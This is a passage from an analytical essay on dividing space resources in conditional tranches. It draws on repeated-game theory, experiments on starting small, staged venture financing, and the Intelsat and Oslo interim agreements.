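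Other assumptions in the model also make the agreement look easier to keep in force. The model assumes that a breaker can take only the current tranche, but one that could also take earlier holdings or the remainder itself would gain far more. It also assumes that everyone discovers a breach immediately, but any delay would let the breaker collect further tranches before being discovered.

### Why the last tranche is a problem

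The model also has no last stage, because the custodian always releases only a fraction of what is left. If the parties agree on a fixed number of tranches, their agreement can fail from the beginning.

The brother and sister have this problem with their five yearly payments of £1,000 each. If the sister had stolen £1,000 from her brother's desk on the first day, she would have lost later payments worth about £3,095 to her. But that calculation assumed both would behave honestly in later years.

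In the fifth year, she has no later payment to lose. If her brother is honest, stealing gains her £1,000, and if he raids her desk, she is better off raiding his too. He is in the same position, so they rob each other. Suppose each ends up with £900 after paying for the broken locks.

If the sister steals in the fourth year, she still loses the fifth payment, but she now expects only £900 from that payment. Because it is a year away, the £900 is worth £810 to her, less than the £1,000 she can steal immediately. She therefore steals in the fourth year, and so does her brother. The same calculation applies to the third year, then the second, and finally the first day.

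This is *backward induction*, which also undermined Schelling's hundred small donations to the Red Cross. It applies here because the only equilibrium of a single stage, taken alone, is for both parties to steal. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. Both parties therefore know that they will steal at the last stage, and with equal tranches, a place in that stage is worth too little for the fear of losing it to deter anyone from stealing at the stage before.

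In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, a synthesis of results on when cooperation can last, Benoît and Krishna (1996) argue that economists pay too much attention to whether a relationship is finite or infinite. In their view, what matters is whether its final part contains a severe enough threat, because such a threat lets the parties cooperate at all the earlier stages. It is useful to compare the possible remedies by whether they provide one.

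### Tranches that never end

One remedy is to keep the release rate constant, so that every tranche is followed by another. In the model this works perfectly, because the temptation and the deterrent shrink together.

But the remainder soon becomes small. If each stage releases 44% of what remains, five releases distribute about 95% of the stock. If the cosmic endowment contains 20 billion times the ordinary matter in the Milky Way, less than one galaxy's worth remains after 41 releases. The parties can foresee that the remainder will eventually be too small to divide usefully, or will take more resources to guard than it contains.

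A schedule with no last tranche may still bring the parties close to a complete division. Once the tranches become trivially small, even a weak reason to be honest may outweigh the gain from a breach.

### An end date that nobody knows

Another remedy is to leave the number of tranches open. If each release has a 10% chance of being the last, the parties multiply their discount factor by 0.9, the chance that another release follows. A discount factor of 0.9 then becomes 0.81, and the highest workable release rate falls from 44% to 38%.

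At every tranche, the parties must be uncertain whether another will follow. If everyone knows that there can be at most ten tranches, they know that the tenth would be the last, and the backward reasoning starts from there. A real chance of stopping early also means that some resources may never reach anyone. With the numbers above, the parties forgo about 14% of the stock on average. They would also have to believe that the custodian would let the remainder go to waste rather than arrange another round.

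An endless horizon is also not enough if the future keeps losing value. Benoît and Krishna describe a game in which two players each earn 2 per round by cooperating. If one cheats, the cheater earns x that round and the victim loses 3. If both cheat, both get nothing. The game never has to end, but the discount factor falls each round and approaches one half.

With a discount factor of one half, all future cooperation is worth 2. If x is 5, a player gains 3 by cheating, so cooperation must fail in some distant round. The players foresee this, so they never cooperate, however patient they are at first. If x is 4, a player gains 2 by cheating, and sufficiently patient players can cooperate forever.

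### Something to lose after the division

A party will also keep to the agreement after the last tranche if a breach would make it lose a continuing benefit, such as trade or access to shared infrastructure. Benoît and Krishna suggest that pensions and other bonuses may serve this purpose in employment contracts. But a continuing benefit only helps if someone can withdraw it. The threat of refusing entry to the European Union, for example, no longer works once a country has joined.

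The benefit can be much smaller if the tranches shrink. With five equal payments of £1,000, each sibling needs something worth about £1,111 to lose a year after the last payment. If they each receive £2,347 in the first year, followed by £1,304, £724, £402 and £223, the total is still £5,000 each, but a benefit worth £248 is enough. It could be a family holiday to which only honest siblings are invited.

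With ten payments that shrink at a constant rate, the final benefit has to be worth only about 0.25% of a party's total share, because each payment protects the slightly larger one before it and the final benefit has to protect only the last payment. But if one party stops valuing the final benefit, it has a reason to cheat on the last payment, and both parties may then expect the other payments to fail too.

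A very large final tranche can also keep the agreement in force until the last stage, without any continuing benefit. If the siblings make the fifth tranche at least 23% larger than the fourth, even a share in the scramble for it is worth more than a theft a year earlier. They can then be honest for four years and fight only in the fifth. This is the simplest form of backloading, but it leaves the largest tranche for the one stage at which nothing restrains them. If a war over the last tranche would destroy half of it, that tranche has to be more than twice the size of the one before.

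### More than one way for a stage to end

Benoît and Krishna also proved in 1985 that patient parties can cooperate for most of a long but finite relationship if every party has at least two equilibria in the one-stage game that give it different payoffs. The parties play the better equilibrium at the end if everyone has kept the agreement, and a worse one after a breach. Since each is an equilibrium, no party has a reason to depart from it alone.

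Two neighbours in space might have such a choice. If both keep their borders open, they gain from trade and neither wants to close its own, but if both guard closed borders, neither wants to open its border alone. The prospect of open borders after the last tranche could then deter either from breaching the agreement during it, provided each values trade more than what it could seize.

The 1996 synthesis describes a way to create several equilibria where none existed. Two players are in a game where one of them would gain 3 by cheating in the last round. At the start, each puts a small sum into a fund, which grows with interest to 6 by the end. They then propose divisions of the fund at the same time and get the money only if their proposals match. If neither has cheated, both propose an equal split. If one has cheated, both propose giving him nothing, so he loses his share of 3, which cancels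 his gain from cheating.

An agreement to divide space could hold back a final portion without fixing the shares of it in advance. If the other party broke the agreement, the honest party would have to insist on a harsh split of that portion, even when a compromise might get it something sooner. Any threat that hurts both sides has this problem. Leaving the final shares open also gives up the advantage of settling them before anyone knows who will be stronger.

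Benoît and Krishna also consider parties who die and are replaced. Cooperation can survive if generations overlap, each receives its best rewards near the end of its life, and any breach ends cooperation for good. This arrangement might suit institutions whose members serve for a limited time. But each generation has to live through many stages, and no government has lasted long enough to see several releases centuries apart.

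A little doubt about motives can also help. The synthesis includes a result in which each player has a small chance of being indifferent to his own payoff and therefore willing to carry out a punishment. If the agreement lasts long enough, even this small risk is enough to sustain cooperation. Advanced AI systems that could inspect each other's goals might remove this doubt, but they might also be able to prove that they would keep a promise.

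### Ten tranches over ten billion years

The *AI 2040* supplement's schedule releases resources in equal tenths, with the second after a century and the third after a millennium. If this pattern continues, the fourth will come after 10,000 years and the tenth after ten billion, about three-quarters of the universe's present age. The question here is how well such a schedule would deter a breach if each release depended on good conduct.

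The ten tranches are equal, so each is a larger share of what remains than the one before. The first takes 10% of the remainder, the sixth 20%, the ninth half and the tenth everything. Suppose the tranches come at equal intervals and the parties have a discount factor of 0.9 per stage. At the eighth tranche, the two still to come are together worth 1.71 times what a party could seize. At the ninth, the one still to come is worth only 0.9 times what a party could seize, and at the tenth there are none to come. The threat of losing future tranches is therefore too weak to protect the last two, and without some benefit beyond the tenth, the whole schedule unravels.

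Longer gaps make this much worse. On the first day, a party that discounts the future at only 0.1% a year would value the tenth due in a century at 90% of a tenth received immediately, and the tenth due in a millennium at 37%. Together they are worth more than what the party could seize, so it would have no reason to cheat if it expected the rest of the schedule to hold.

Once the century has passed, however, the next release is 900 years away and worth only 41% of the current one. The release after that is nearly 10,000 years away and worth almost nothing. The party therefore gains by breaching the agreement at the second tranche. Its rival can work this out in advance, so the agreement could also break down at the first tranche.

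The schedule deters a breach on the first day only if the parties' discount rate is below about 0.18% a year, even if both expect honest conduct at every later stage. The limit is about 0.019% at the hundred-year mark and falls by a factor of ten at each later stage, reaching roughly two parts in ten billion a year by the eighth tranche. At the ninth, no positive discount rate is low enough. A party would have to care about the distant future almost exactly as much as the present and be almost certain that the agreement and its own successors would survive.

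Some parties might be that patient. An AI system built to maximise something over the whole future might not discount for time. But it would still have to allow for the chance that the agreement fails, and if that chance is even one in a million each year, the condition is not met from the fifth tranche onwards.

Larger tranches could not make up for such long gaps. At 0.1% a year, the fourth release would have to be about 8,000 times as large as the third to make up for the 9,000 years between them. The next gap would require a factor of more than 10³⁸, far more than the cosmic endowment could supply.

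A result by Bernheim and Dasgupta, which Benoît and Krishna explain, suggests how fast the gaps could safely grow. It covers relationships that never end but in which the value of the next stage falls towards zero. Cooperation is impossible in these relationships if the parties can only keep the agreement or break it outright, and breaking it is the only one-stage equilibrium.

If the parties can cooperate to varying degrees, a little cooperation may survive, because a small enough concession creates only a small temptation. But this requires the value of the next stage to fall slowly enough. For a party with a constant yearly discount rate, the gaps between stages can grow by any factor below two, but tenfold growth is too fast. Even when the condition is met, the parties would cooperate less and less.

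Equal gaps between releases avoid most of these difficulties. If the releases came once a century, a party discounting at 0.1% a year would have a discount factor of about 0.9 per century. The parties could release up to 44% of the remainder each time. They could instead release ten smaller fixed amounts if they also had a continuing benefit to keep the agreement in force after the last release. The process would take centuries instead of billions of years, which would leave much less time to correct mistakes or to include people who do not yet exist.

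The alternative that allocates space in shells 1,000 light-years thick has a different advantage, because each shell is larger than the last. The second has seven times the volume of the first. If resources are proportional to volume and each party expects a fixed share, the second shell alone would deter a breach in the first even if it came 1,900 years later, again discounting at 0.1% a year. The tenth shell is only 25% larger than the ninth, so it would deter a breach in the ninth only if it came within about 220 years. The growth in volume therefore helps most at the start, when the parties know each other least, and soon becomes too slow to make up for a long wait.

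A party may also have to wait long after the release date to use what it receives. A ship needs more than two million years to reach the nearest large galaxy. If a share is worth something only once its owner arrives, the threat of losing it will barely deter a party with any ordinary discount rate. In the *AI 2040* epilogue, however, people may sell their claims. A claim on a distant galaxy could then have a price on the day of its release, so a party that lost the right to receive it would lose something of value in the near future. For the most remote tranches, deterrence may therefore depend on whether there are patient buyers.

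## What have experiments on starting small found?

The calculations so far assume parties who work out exactly how much they would lose from a breach. Economists have also had people, usually students, play such games for money in sessions of an hour or two. In several of these experiments, people cooperated more when the stakes started low and rose. The advantage depends on how much of a risk the players pose to each other at the outset, and in one recent study small steps reduced joint earnings when that risk was low.

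The experiments test different benefits of staging. Some limit what a player can lose at once, some hold back a reward, and some mainly let players learn what to expect of their partners.

### Two rounds and a fixed total

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs of students play this game twice. In each round, a player has a sum of tokens and either keeps it or sends it to his partner, who receives three times as much. The sums for the two rounds add up to 10, and the experimenters varied the split. If the sum in a round is 5 tokens and both players send it, each gets 15. If only one sends it, he gets nothing and the other gets 20.

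Two players who know each other to be selfish will keep their tokens in both rounds, by backward induction. But many people will cooperate with someone who seems likely enough to do the same, which gives a selfish player a reason to pose as a cooperator at first. With an even split, he gives up 5 tokens by posing and can gain 15 in the second round. If 9 of the 10 tokens are left for the second round, he gives up only 1 and can gain 27. More people then cooperate in the first round, but their partners learn less from it, and the temptation to keep tokens in the second round is greater. Andreoni and Samuelson found that pairs earned most when about two-thirds of the tokens were left for the second round.

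In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) asked whether players would find this split themselves. In two new sessions at the University of Wisconsin, 44 students each played 20 games, with a different partner every time. Before each game, both players proposed a split, and the computer picked one at random. The comparison group was the 110 students in the original experiment, where the computer drew the splits.

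In the first six games, 61% of the players tended to put the larger sum in the first round. By the last six games, 54% put it in the second. In a separate session of 40 games with 22 students, the proportion starting small rose from 45% to 64%. The most profitable split again put close to two-thirds in the second round.

In the last ten games, players who chose their own splits earned about 10% more than players given random splits. The gap was 19% when the second round carried between 40% and 60% of the total. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players took a partner's proposal as a sign of the partner's intentions, though people who propose such splits may simply be more cooperative. Neither difference was statistically significant over all 20 games.

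Cooperation also remained low. A pair earns 20 tokens if neither player ever cooperates and 60 if both always do. In the last ten games, pairs averaged about 24 tokens with random splits and 27 with chosen splits.

This is the experiment closest to dividing a fixed stock into tranches. The best schedule left the larger part for the final round, when a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. To the extent that this worked, it was because some people cooperated even then. Players who defected in the first round still played the second. The only penalty was that their partner might stop cooperating, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a deferred reward from that of learning about partners.

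### Rising stakes in a group

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested rising stakes with 256 students in Beijing, in 64 groups of four. In every period each student received 20 points and decided whether to contribute that period's stake to a common project. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. Otherwise, those who had contributed lost their stake. The students could not talk to each other, learned only whether all four had contributed, and did not know what the later stakes would be.

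Some groups faced a high stake, usually 14 points, in all twelve periods. Others had a stake of 2 for six periods and then jumped to the high stake. In the gradual groups, the stake rose by 2 each period, reaching the high level in the seventh. In the last period, 11 of the 18 gradual groups succeeded, compared with 6 of the 18 whose stake jumped and 3 of the 18 that started high. Averaged over the last six periods, the gradual groups' advantage over those that started high is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the evidence that they did better than the groups whose stake jumped is weaker (p = 0.06).

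Because all four students must pay, small doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the group. A student gains on average from paying only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that the other three will all pay. If they decide independently, she has to be about 79% sure of each. In the first period, more than 90% of students paid a stake of 2, but only 60% paid the high stake. If four students each pay with a probability of 90%, independently of one another, all four pay about 66% of the time, compared with 13% if the probability is 60%.

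A low first stake helped groups succeed at the start, which mattered because groups that had failed once rarely recovered. When the stake then jumped from 2 to 14, the share of students who paid fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by about 40.

This experiment isolates the effect of learning what to expect of others, which is easier when an early mistake does little harm. It offers no deferred reward for cooperating, because the stakes followed the same schedule whatever a group had done. It also offers no temptation to breach, since nobody gains by failing to contribute when the others do. It is therefore closer to a situation where two powers both want to keep an agreement but doubt each other than to one where each is tempted to take everything.

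The experimenters then reshuffled the students into new groups. Students from the gradual groups were more likely to pay at first (86% against 74%), but the difference disappeared by the next period. Their confidence in one set of partners did not last long among strangers, which is discouraging for an agreement that has to outlive many governments.

Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) registered *One Step at a Time* in a public trial registry five years after running the experiment, so the entry does not show which comparisons they had planned beforehand. Andreoni and colleagues cite a similar 2016 finding by Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu that rising stakes can help both in games like this one and in contributions to a public good.

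Ye and colleagues describe a contrary result from a 2013 experiment, in which Offerman and van der Veen used subsidies to revive cooperation after it had failed. When the final subsidy was substantial, a sudden increase worked better than a gradual one. Gradual steps may therefore be better for building an agreement than for repairing one.

### Adding members slowly

A division between two powers might later have to include others. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), studied groups that grow in this way. In his game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and does best by matching the lowest number in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns $0.90, and if everyone picks 1, each earns $0.30. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 loses $0.30. In earlier experiments, 86% of pairs had settled on 7 by the fifth period, while every group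 of eight or more had fallen to 1.

Weber started with two players and added others, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. The newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier period in nine sessions and nothing in the other three. Five other groups started with twelve players.

All five groups that started with twelve members fell to 1, as did all three groups with uninformed newcomers. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached full size, three were between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. The sample is small, and if each group counts as one observation, the difference between informed growth and starting large has a p-value just under 0.1, even on a one-sided test.

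In a related experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide how fast each group should grow. All four managers expanded too quickly, and the lowest number dropped. Two started over, grew their groups more slowly and reached twelve players with lowest numbers of 6 and 7.

What each player could win or lose stayed the same as the group grew, and no reward was deferred, so these results concern players' expectations about their partners. They support letting new parties inspect the record before they join. But in one session the players came to expect the lowest number to fall by 1 whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their own choices in advance. Parties to a staged division might similarly come to expect a little cheating each time resources are released.

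### When small steps cost more than they save

Other experiments, by Kurzban and colleagues in 2001 and by Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund in 2007, let people give to a single fund little by little, as in Schelling's Red Cross example. The 2007 study tested Marx and Matthews's model. A donor in such a game can give a little, see whether others follow and stop if they don't, so the design bears mainly on limited exposure.

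Kurzban and Rigdon (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, compared making small, rising investments in a partner to making a single investment, investments that could only shrink, or investments of any size. They describe their results as mixed.

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) helps explain why results might vary. Its participants were 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz, who earned about €33 each. In each round, a sender decided whether to trust a receiver, who then either returned the trust or defaulted. Without trust, the sender got 24 points and the receiver 15. With high trust, the sender got 56 and the receiver 42 if the receiver returned it, but 0 and 80 if he defaulted. In half the sessions, senders could also choose low or medium trust, with smaller possible gains and losses. Each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, and the receivers'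 points shrank by a third every round, which gave them a discount factor of 0.5. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and the players knew this.

Consider a sender who has to choose between high trust and none. A cheat costs her 24 points once, after which she stops trusting him. A reliable receiver earns her an extra 32 points a round, for four rounds on average. If *m* is the proportion of receivers who are reliable, trusting pays when

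4 × 32 × m ≥ 24 × (1 − m),

which holds if *m* is at least about 16%. The computers already supply 12.5%, so a few honest students are enough. With lower gains from trust, as in two other versions of the game, the threshold rises to 33%.

The table shows how much of the joint gain from full cooperation the players achieved in each version.

| Version of the game | With small steps | All or nothing |
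|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33% | 46% |
| Larger loss if the receiver defaults | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gain for the sender | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gain, and three receivers in eight always default | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. In the baseline game, most senders who had to choose all or nothing took the risk, while senders who could start small spent the early rounds testing their partners and missed the larger gains. When three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted, the all-or-nothing senders mostly refused to trust anyone, and allowing small steps preserved some cooperation.

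Senders in both versions could withhold all further trust after a default, so the comparison isolates the effect of small steps. The threat of withholding was too weak to deter a selfish receiver, who would gain 38 points at once by defaulting on high trust and lose future rounds worth 27. Kartal and colleagues think the receivers who returned high trust were either considerate or mistaken about which choice would earn them the most.

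Selfish receivers had a better reason to return low trust. A receiver who does so gives up 20 points now, but if the sender moves up to medium trust in the next round, he can default and gain the equivalent of 28.5 points. He is the impostor in Watson's theory, who waits for higher stakes. In the first round of the baseline game, human receivers returned low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. Returning low trust was therefore poor evidence that a receiver would return higher trust.

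Testing partners with a small amount of trust first may even make them less reliable. Receivers tended to return high trust more often when senders could not choose a lower level of trust. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal that default is normal or teach players to think more strategically.

In dividing space, the loss from misplaced trust could be far larger than in these games. If a sender lost 240 points when cheated instead of 24, she would gain from all-or-nothing trust only if at least about 65% of receivers were reliable. The case for small steps is therefore stronger for space, although they would still cause delay.

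Some relationships succeed without a testing period. In a 2004 experiment by Brown and co-authors, which Kartal and colleagues summarise, employers and workers dealt with each other over a limited number of rounds. The successful pairs began with high wages and high effort.

### When someone else does the withholding

In Kartal and colleagues' games, the sender who was cheated does the withholding. She has a selfish reason to, because trusting a known cheat again would probably lose her more money. Even so, in games that lasted at least four rounds, between 6% and 16% of senders, depending on the version, gave cheats another chance by punishing a default only mildly or for a limited time.

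In the arrangement closest to conditional staging, a third party or the whole group would withhold a payment that a cheat was otherwise due. None of the experiments described above does this, though some researchers have studied related penalties. Charness and Yang let groups vote on their own membership in a 2014 experiment, and Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman studied the threat of expulsion in 2005. But expulsion removes someone from future joint production, while a custodian would have to refuse them a share of a stock that already exists.

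Andreoni and colleagues also conclude from research on punishment that the results can be destructive when experimenters give players the power to punish each other, but that enforcement can work better when the players themselves choose to delegate it. This is a reason to let the parties choose the custodian, but it doesn't show whether the custodian would carry out the penalty.

### What the players could not do

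The sums in these experiments were small. Weber's players could earn at most $0.90 a period, and the students in Beijing took home about $3, enough for a day or two of meals on campus. People who keep a promise to give up a few dollars may not do the same when a galaxy is at stake. The players also didn't have to wait long for later payments. Kartal and colleagues imitated impatience by shrinking the receivers' points and ending games at random. This reproduces the arithmetic of discounting but not the doubt about who will govern a state in a thousand years.

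The players also had no way to seize money that the experimenters had not yet paid out. In Andreoni and Samuelson's game, a player who keeps his tokens in the first round gains only that round's sum. If he could also take his partner's tokens for the second round, he would gain 10 tokens however the experimenters split the total between the rounds, and starting small would no longer limit his partner's loss. The game in Ho and Weigelt's *Trust building among strangers* is a little closer to this, because players can take the shared gains at every stage.

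Early winnings also gave nobody power over the others. Ye and colleagues paid some groups a larger fee for turning up, to check whether having more money changed behaviour, and found no significant effect on how often those groups succeeded. But these students could not use the extra money to force anyone to contribute, and every player received the same 20 points at the start of each period. Similarly, a receiver who defaulted on high trust had 80 points instead of 42, but the sender could still refuse to trust him in the next round. By contrast, a settler who had used the first tranche to build a fleet might be able to take the withheld resources without the others' consent.

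## What must the first agreement fix, and what can it leave for later stages?

The players in those experiments knew from the start what each choice would pay. Parties dividing space would have to write their own rules without knowing what future technology will allow or who will exist in a thousand years. Any agreement they sign will be an *incomplete contract*, meaning that it leaves some future circumstances or terms for them to settle later.

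Leaving terms open brings back the hold-up problem that Pitchford and Snyder's seller faced, because once one party has committed, the other can press for better terms. Suppose a small state dismantles its launch sites in return for a share of later tranches, and the parties leave the size of that share for future talks. By then, the state can no longer threaten to launch anything, so its rivals can offer it very little. If it foresees this, it will keep its launch sites. Small reciprocal steps reduce the danger, but the parties still need to know what they will receive for each step.

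### Lessons from financing a business in rounds

People who invest in new businesses often face hold-up, because nobody can legally force a founder to keep working. Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, show that the founder's freedom to quit limits how much he can credibly promise to repay. Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, shows that this freedom can stop an investor from financing even a profitable business up front, since the founder could bargain down her claim once she had invested. Paying in stages reduces this problem, because the early rounds create collateral that supports the later ones.

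Suppose a founder needs £100,000 to build a business that will be worth £180,000 once finished, and he promises the investor £120,000 of that. If she pays everything at the start, he spends it on specialised equipment that is worthless without him. He can then threaten to quit unless she accepts less. If they split the £180,000 equally, she gets £90,000 and loses £10,000, so she won't invest.

Now suppose she pays in two rounds of £50,000, a year apart, and can stop after the first. If he threatens to quit as soon as he has the first payment, she can refuse to make the second. They then have £130,000 left to share, the value of the finished business minus the second payment. Her half is £65,000, which leaves her £15,000 ahead overall.

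A year later, his work has produced a prototype that she could sell for £60,000 without him. If he threatens to quit after the second payment, she can fall back on the prototype. She gets its £60,000 plus half of the other £120,000, so she is £20,000 ahead. He can never leave her with less than she has put in.

But an investor who can stop paying can also exploit the founder. If their first agreement left the second round's terms open and nobody else will finance the founder, the investor can offer him barely enough to make finishing worthwhile. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005) modelled this numerically in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*. In their model, founders who expected such treatment put in less effort from the start. In many cases both sides did better when the investor paid everything up front, even though founders then kept failing projects going. Paying in stages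 always did better than paying up front if the investor committed to bringing in other investors on competitive terms for the second round.

In a division of space, the custodian would be in the investor's position, and a party that disliked the terms of the next tranche couldn't take its claim to another custodian. The party's main protection would be whatever terms the first agreement set for later tranches.

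Investors do seem to stage their payments more where they have more to fear. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied 794 venture-backed firms. Investors checked on a firm more often when it had fewer tangible assets, spent more on research, or had a high market value relative to its assets. They also kept the option to abandon firms that were unlikely to go public.

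Staged contracts differ in how much they settle in advance. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, examined 464 financing rounds in 290 German firms between 1991 and 2004. Investors used staging in 70% of the cases. In 59% of these, the parties negotiated each round separately. In 17%, the first contract set milestones, such as a working prototype or a revenue target, and obliged the investor to pay once the firm reached them. The remaining 24% combined the two. Separate negotiation fell from 86% of staged cases before 1998 to 47% after 2000.

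In the published version of their study, Bienz and Hirsch (2011) report that contracts spelled out later funding more fully when a firm had no suitable alternative source of finance. This fits the theory, since these firms were the easiest to exploit. By the same logic, the weaker parties to a division gain the most from settling later terms at the start.

### What the parties have to settle first

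Withholding a tranche deters a party from breaching only if that party can estimate what it will receive for complying and what it will lose by breaching. An agreement that allows such estimates is much closer to a contract with milestones than to one the parties negotiate every round.

The first agreement therefore needs a formula for sharing later tranches, but it does not have to state amounts, which nobody can know yet. A formula such as "half of the usable matter in each region" would still work if the surveys turned out to be wrong. A formula that depends on the parties' later strength or numbers would give them a reason to increase either before the release. For example, shares based on population in the year of release would reward cloning. Using a population count from a fixed date in the past would avoid this.

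The first agreement also needs to define a breach in a way that others can check. Bienz and Hirsch consider the availability of enforceable milestones extremely important in practice, and complain that theorists have largely ignored it. Inspectors could establish whether a party sent an armed probe across a boundary, but they might never agree on whether it had acted "in good faith". If they came only in the years before a release, a party could break the agreement early and hide the evidence before they arrived. Bienz and Hirsch cite a 2003 model by Cornelli and Yosha with a similar problem, in which founders manipulate information to make their firms look better before the next funding round.

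The first agreement must give someone the authority to decide whether a party has breached it, and must say what happens if the decision-makers deadlock. If a deadlock stops the release of withheld resources, one party can block an honest rival's tranche by refusing to agree that the rival has complied. If the release goes ahead anyway, a party that cheated can keep its own tranche by blocking the verdict.

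The first agreement must also specify the penalty, including who receives the forfeited share. If the share goes to the other parties, they profit from false accusations. If it stays locked away, nobody profits, but the resources go unused.

The 1964 agreement that set up Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, shows how specific such terms can be, at least for simple offences. If the organisation suspended a member's rights for not paying its share of the costs, and the member still hadn't paid at least three months later, the governing committee could treat its country as having withdrawn, after considering any statement it wished to make.

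### What can wait

The parties can leave other questions open if the answers won't greatly change what a later share is worth. They don't need to decide now whether anyone may dismantle stars, for example. But if a later vote could ban one party's main use of its territory, that party could not count on its share being worth much. An early promise to apply restrictions equally to everyone would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the same ban can hurt one party far more than another.

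The parties can also postpone the claims of those they don't yet recognise, such as future states, people not yet born or AI systems. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the rights of AIs and the use of space resources as examples of questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide, which makes temporary commitments especially attractive. The founding parties can leave room for newcomers without deciding who they will be. Intelsat's founders agreed to reduce their own quotas proportionally as others joined, but capped the newcomers' combined original quotas at 17%, so each founder knew it could lose no more than about a sixth of its quota to them. The parties to a division could similarly reserve a fixed part of every tranche and decide later who should get it.

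The procedure for later rounds can also wait. The parties can decide whether to assign particular galaxies by auction, lottery or elected assembly based on what they learn from the first round. Until then, they need to know only how much each will be entitled to and what happens if they can't agree on a procedure.

### How vague shares weaken the incentive to comply

In the inheritance example, the siblings had agreed to take £1,000 a year each. If the sister stole £1,000 on the first day, she would therefore lose later payments worth about £3,095, assuming both would otherwise stay honest.

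Suppose instead they had agreed only to "work out a fair split" each year. If she is honest, she expects £1,000 a year. If she steals, she still expects to talk her brother into giving her £700 a year, because he can't withdraw money without her signature. Stealing then costs her only £300 a year, worth about £928 today. That is less than the £1,000 she would gain, so she now steals, even though the account holds the same money and she is just as patient.

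Withholding resources deters a power from cheating only to the extent that it expects to get more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. If two powers leave the division of the next share of the withheld resources to later negotiation, strength will probably count for more than past conduct. So a power that expects to dominate the talks has little to lose by a breach, and so does one that expects to get almost nothing. A breach that makes a power stronger could even increase its later share.

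Uncertainty about the contents of a tranche does much less harm. If the tranche is equally likely to hold 20% more or 20% less than expected, a party that values every extra unit equally still has as much to lose, on average, as it would if the amount were certain.

Vagueness about the later shares can even help at first. If both powers expect to win 70% of the later tranches, each has more to lose by breaking the agreement than it would under an equal split, and both may sign an agreement that neither would accept if it spelled out the shares. But at least one of them must be wrong, and its reason to comply weakens as the talks approach and it realises that it will get less.

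### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites under an agreement its members knew was temporary. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why this suited both sides. The United States led in the technology and wanted to move fast. The European countries expected the American lead to shrink, so they wanted to negotiate permanent terms later, when their position would be stronger.

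The interim agreement gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. The United States could therefore shape early choices, such as the type of satellite, and in return it promised to renegotiate.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) left open whether the interim arrangements should become permanent or give way to a new international organisation, but it set out how the members would decide. The governing committee had to report by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Whatever the conference decided, the new arrangements had to protect existing investments, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union,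 and give all parties a say in general policy.

The members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions, so the later talks could change who controlled the system without threatening anyone's investment. An agreement dividing space could similarly fix each party's share of the resources and leave voting rights to be settled later.

The members aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970 but took until February 1973. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis of the final text. It capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system, to Intelsat itself.

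The Intelsat case is encouraging because its strongest member, the United States, gave up its majority on terms it had expected to be less favourable. But the United States had reasons to accept this that a leading space power might not have. It wanted influence over developing countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build or host ground stations. Forethought also points out that a country may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow. Another difference is that nobody could use an early share of Intelsat to seize the rest.

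### The Oslo process

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) also began with an interim agreement. Their Declaration of Principles of September 1993 provided for Palestinian self-government in parts of the West Bank and Gaza for up to five years. It left the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements and borders, to later talks on a permanent agreement. A second interim agreement in 1995 committed Israel to further withdrawals in stages. The five years ended in May 1999 without a permanent agreement. A summit at Camp David failed in July 2000, a Palestinian uprising began that September, and talks at Taba in January 2001 also ended without agreement.

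People disagree about why the process failed. Some mainly blame violent opponents on both sides. An Israeli settler killed 29 Palestinian worshippers in Hebron in 1994, Hamas and Islamic Jihad carried out suicide bombings, and an Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. Six months later, after more bombings, Israelis narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the agreements. On this view, the process might have succeeded if Rabin had lived.

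Others blame one side's conduct. Many Israelis argue that the Palestinian leadership did too little to stop attacks and never fully accepted Israel. Many Palestinians argue that Israel delayed withdrawals, restricted their movement and kept building on the land under negotiation. The 1993 declaration did not explicitly freeze settlements, and by 2000 the number of settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, had grown by more than half.

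People also disagree about why the final talks failed. Bill Clinton and the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, blamed the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, for rejecting the proposals at Camp David. Robert Malley, a member of the American team, argued that all three sides had made serious mistakes. Perhaps no terms on Jerusalem and refugees would have been acceptable to both peoples, in which case a different timetable would not have helped.

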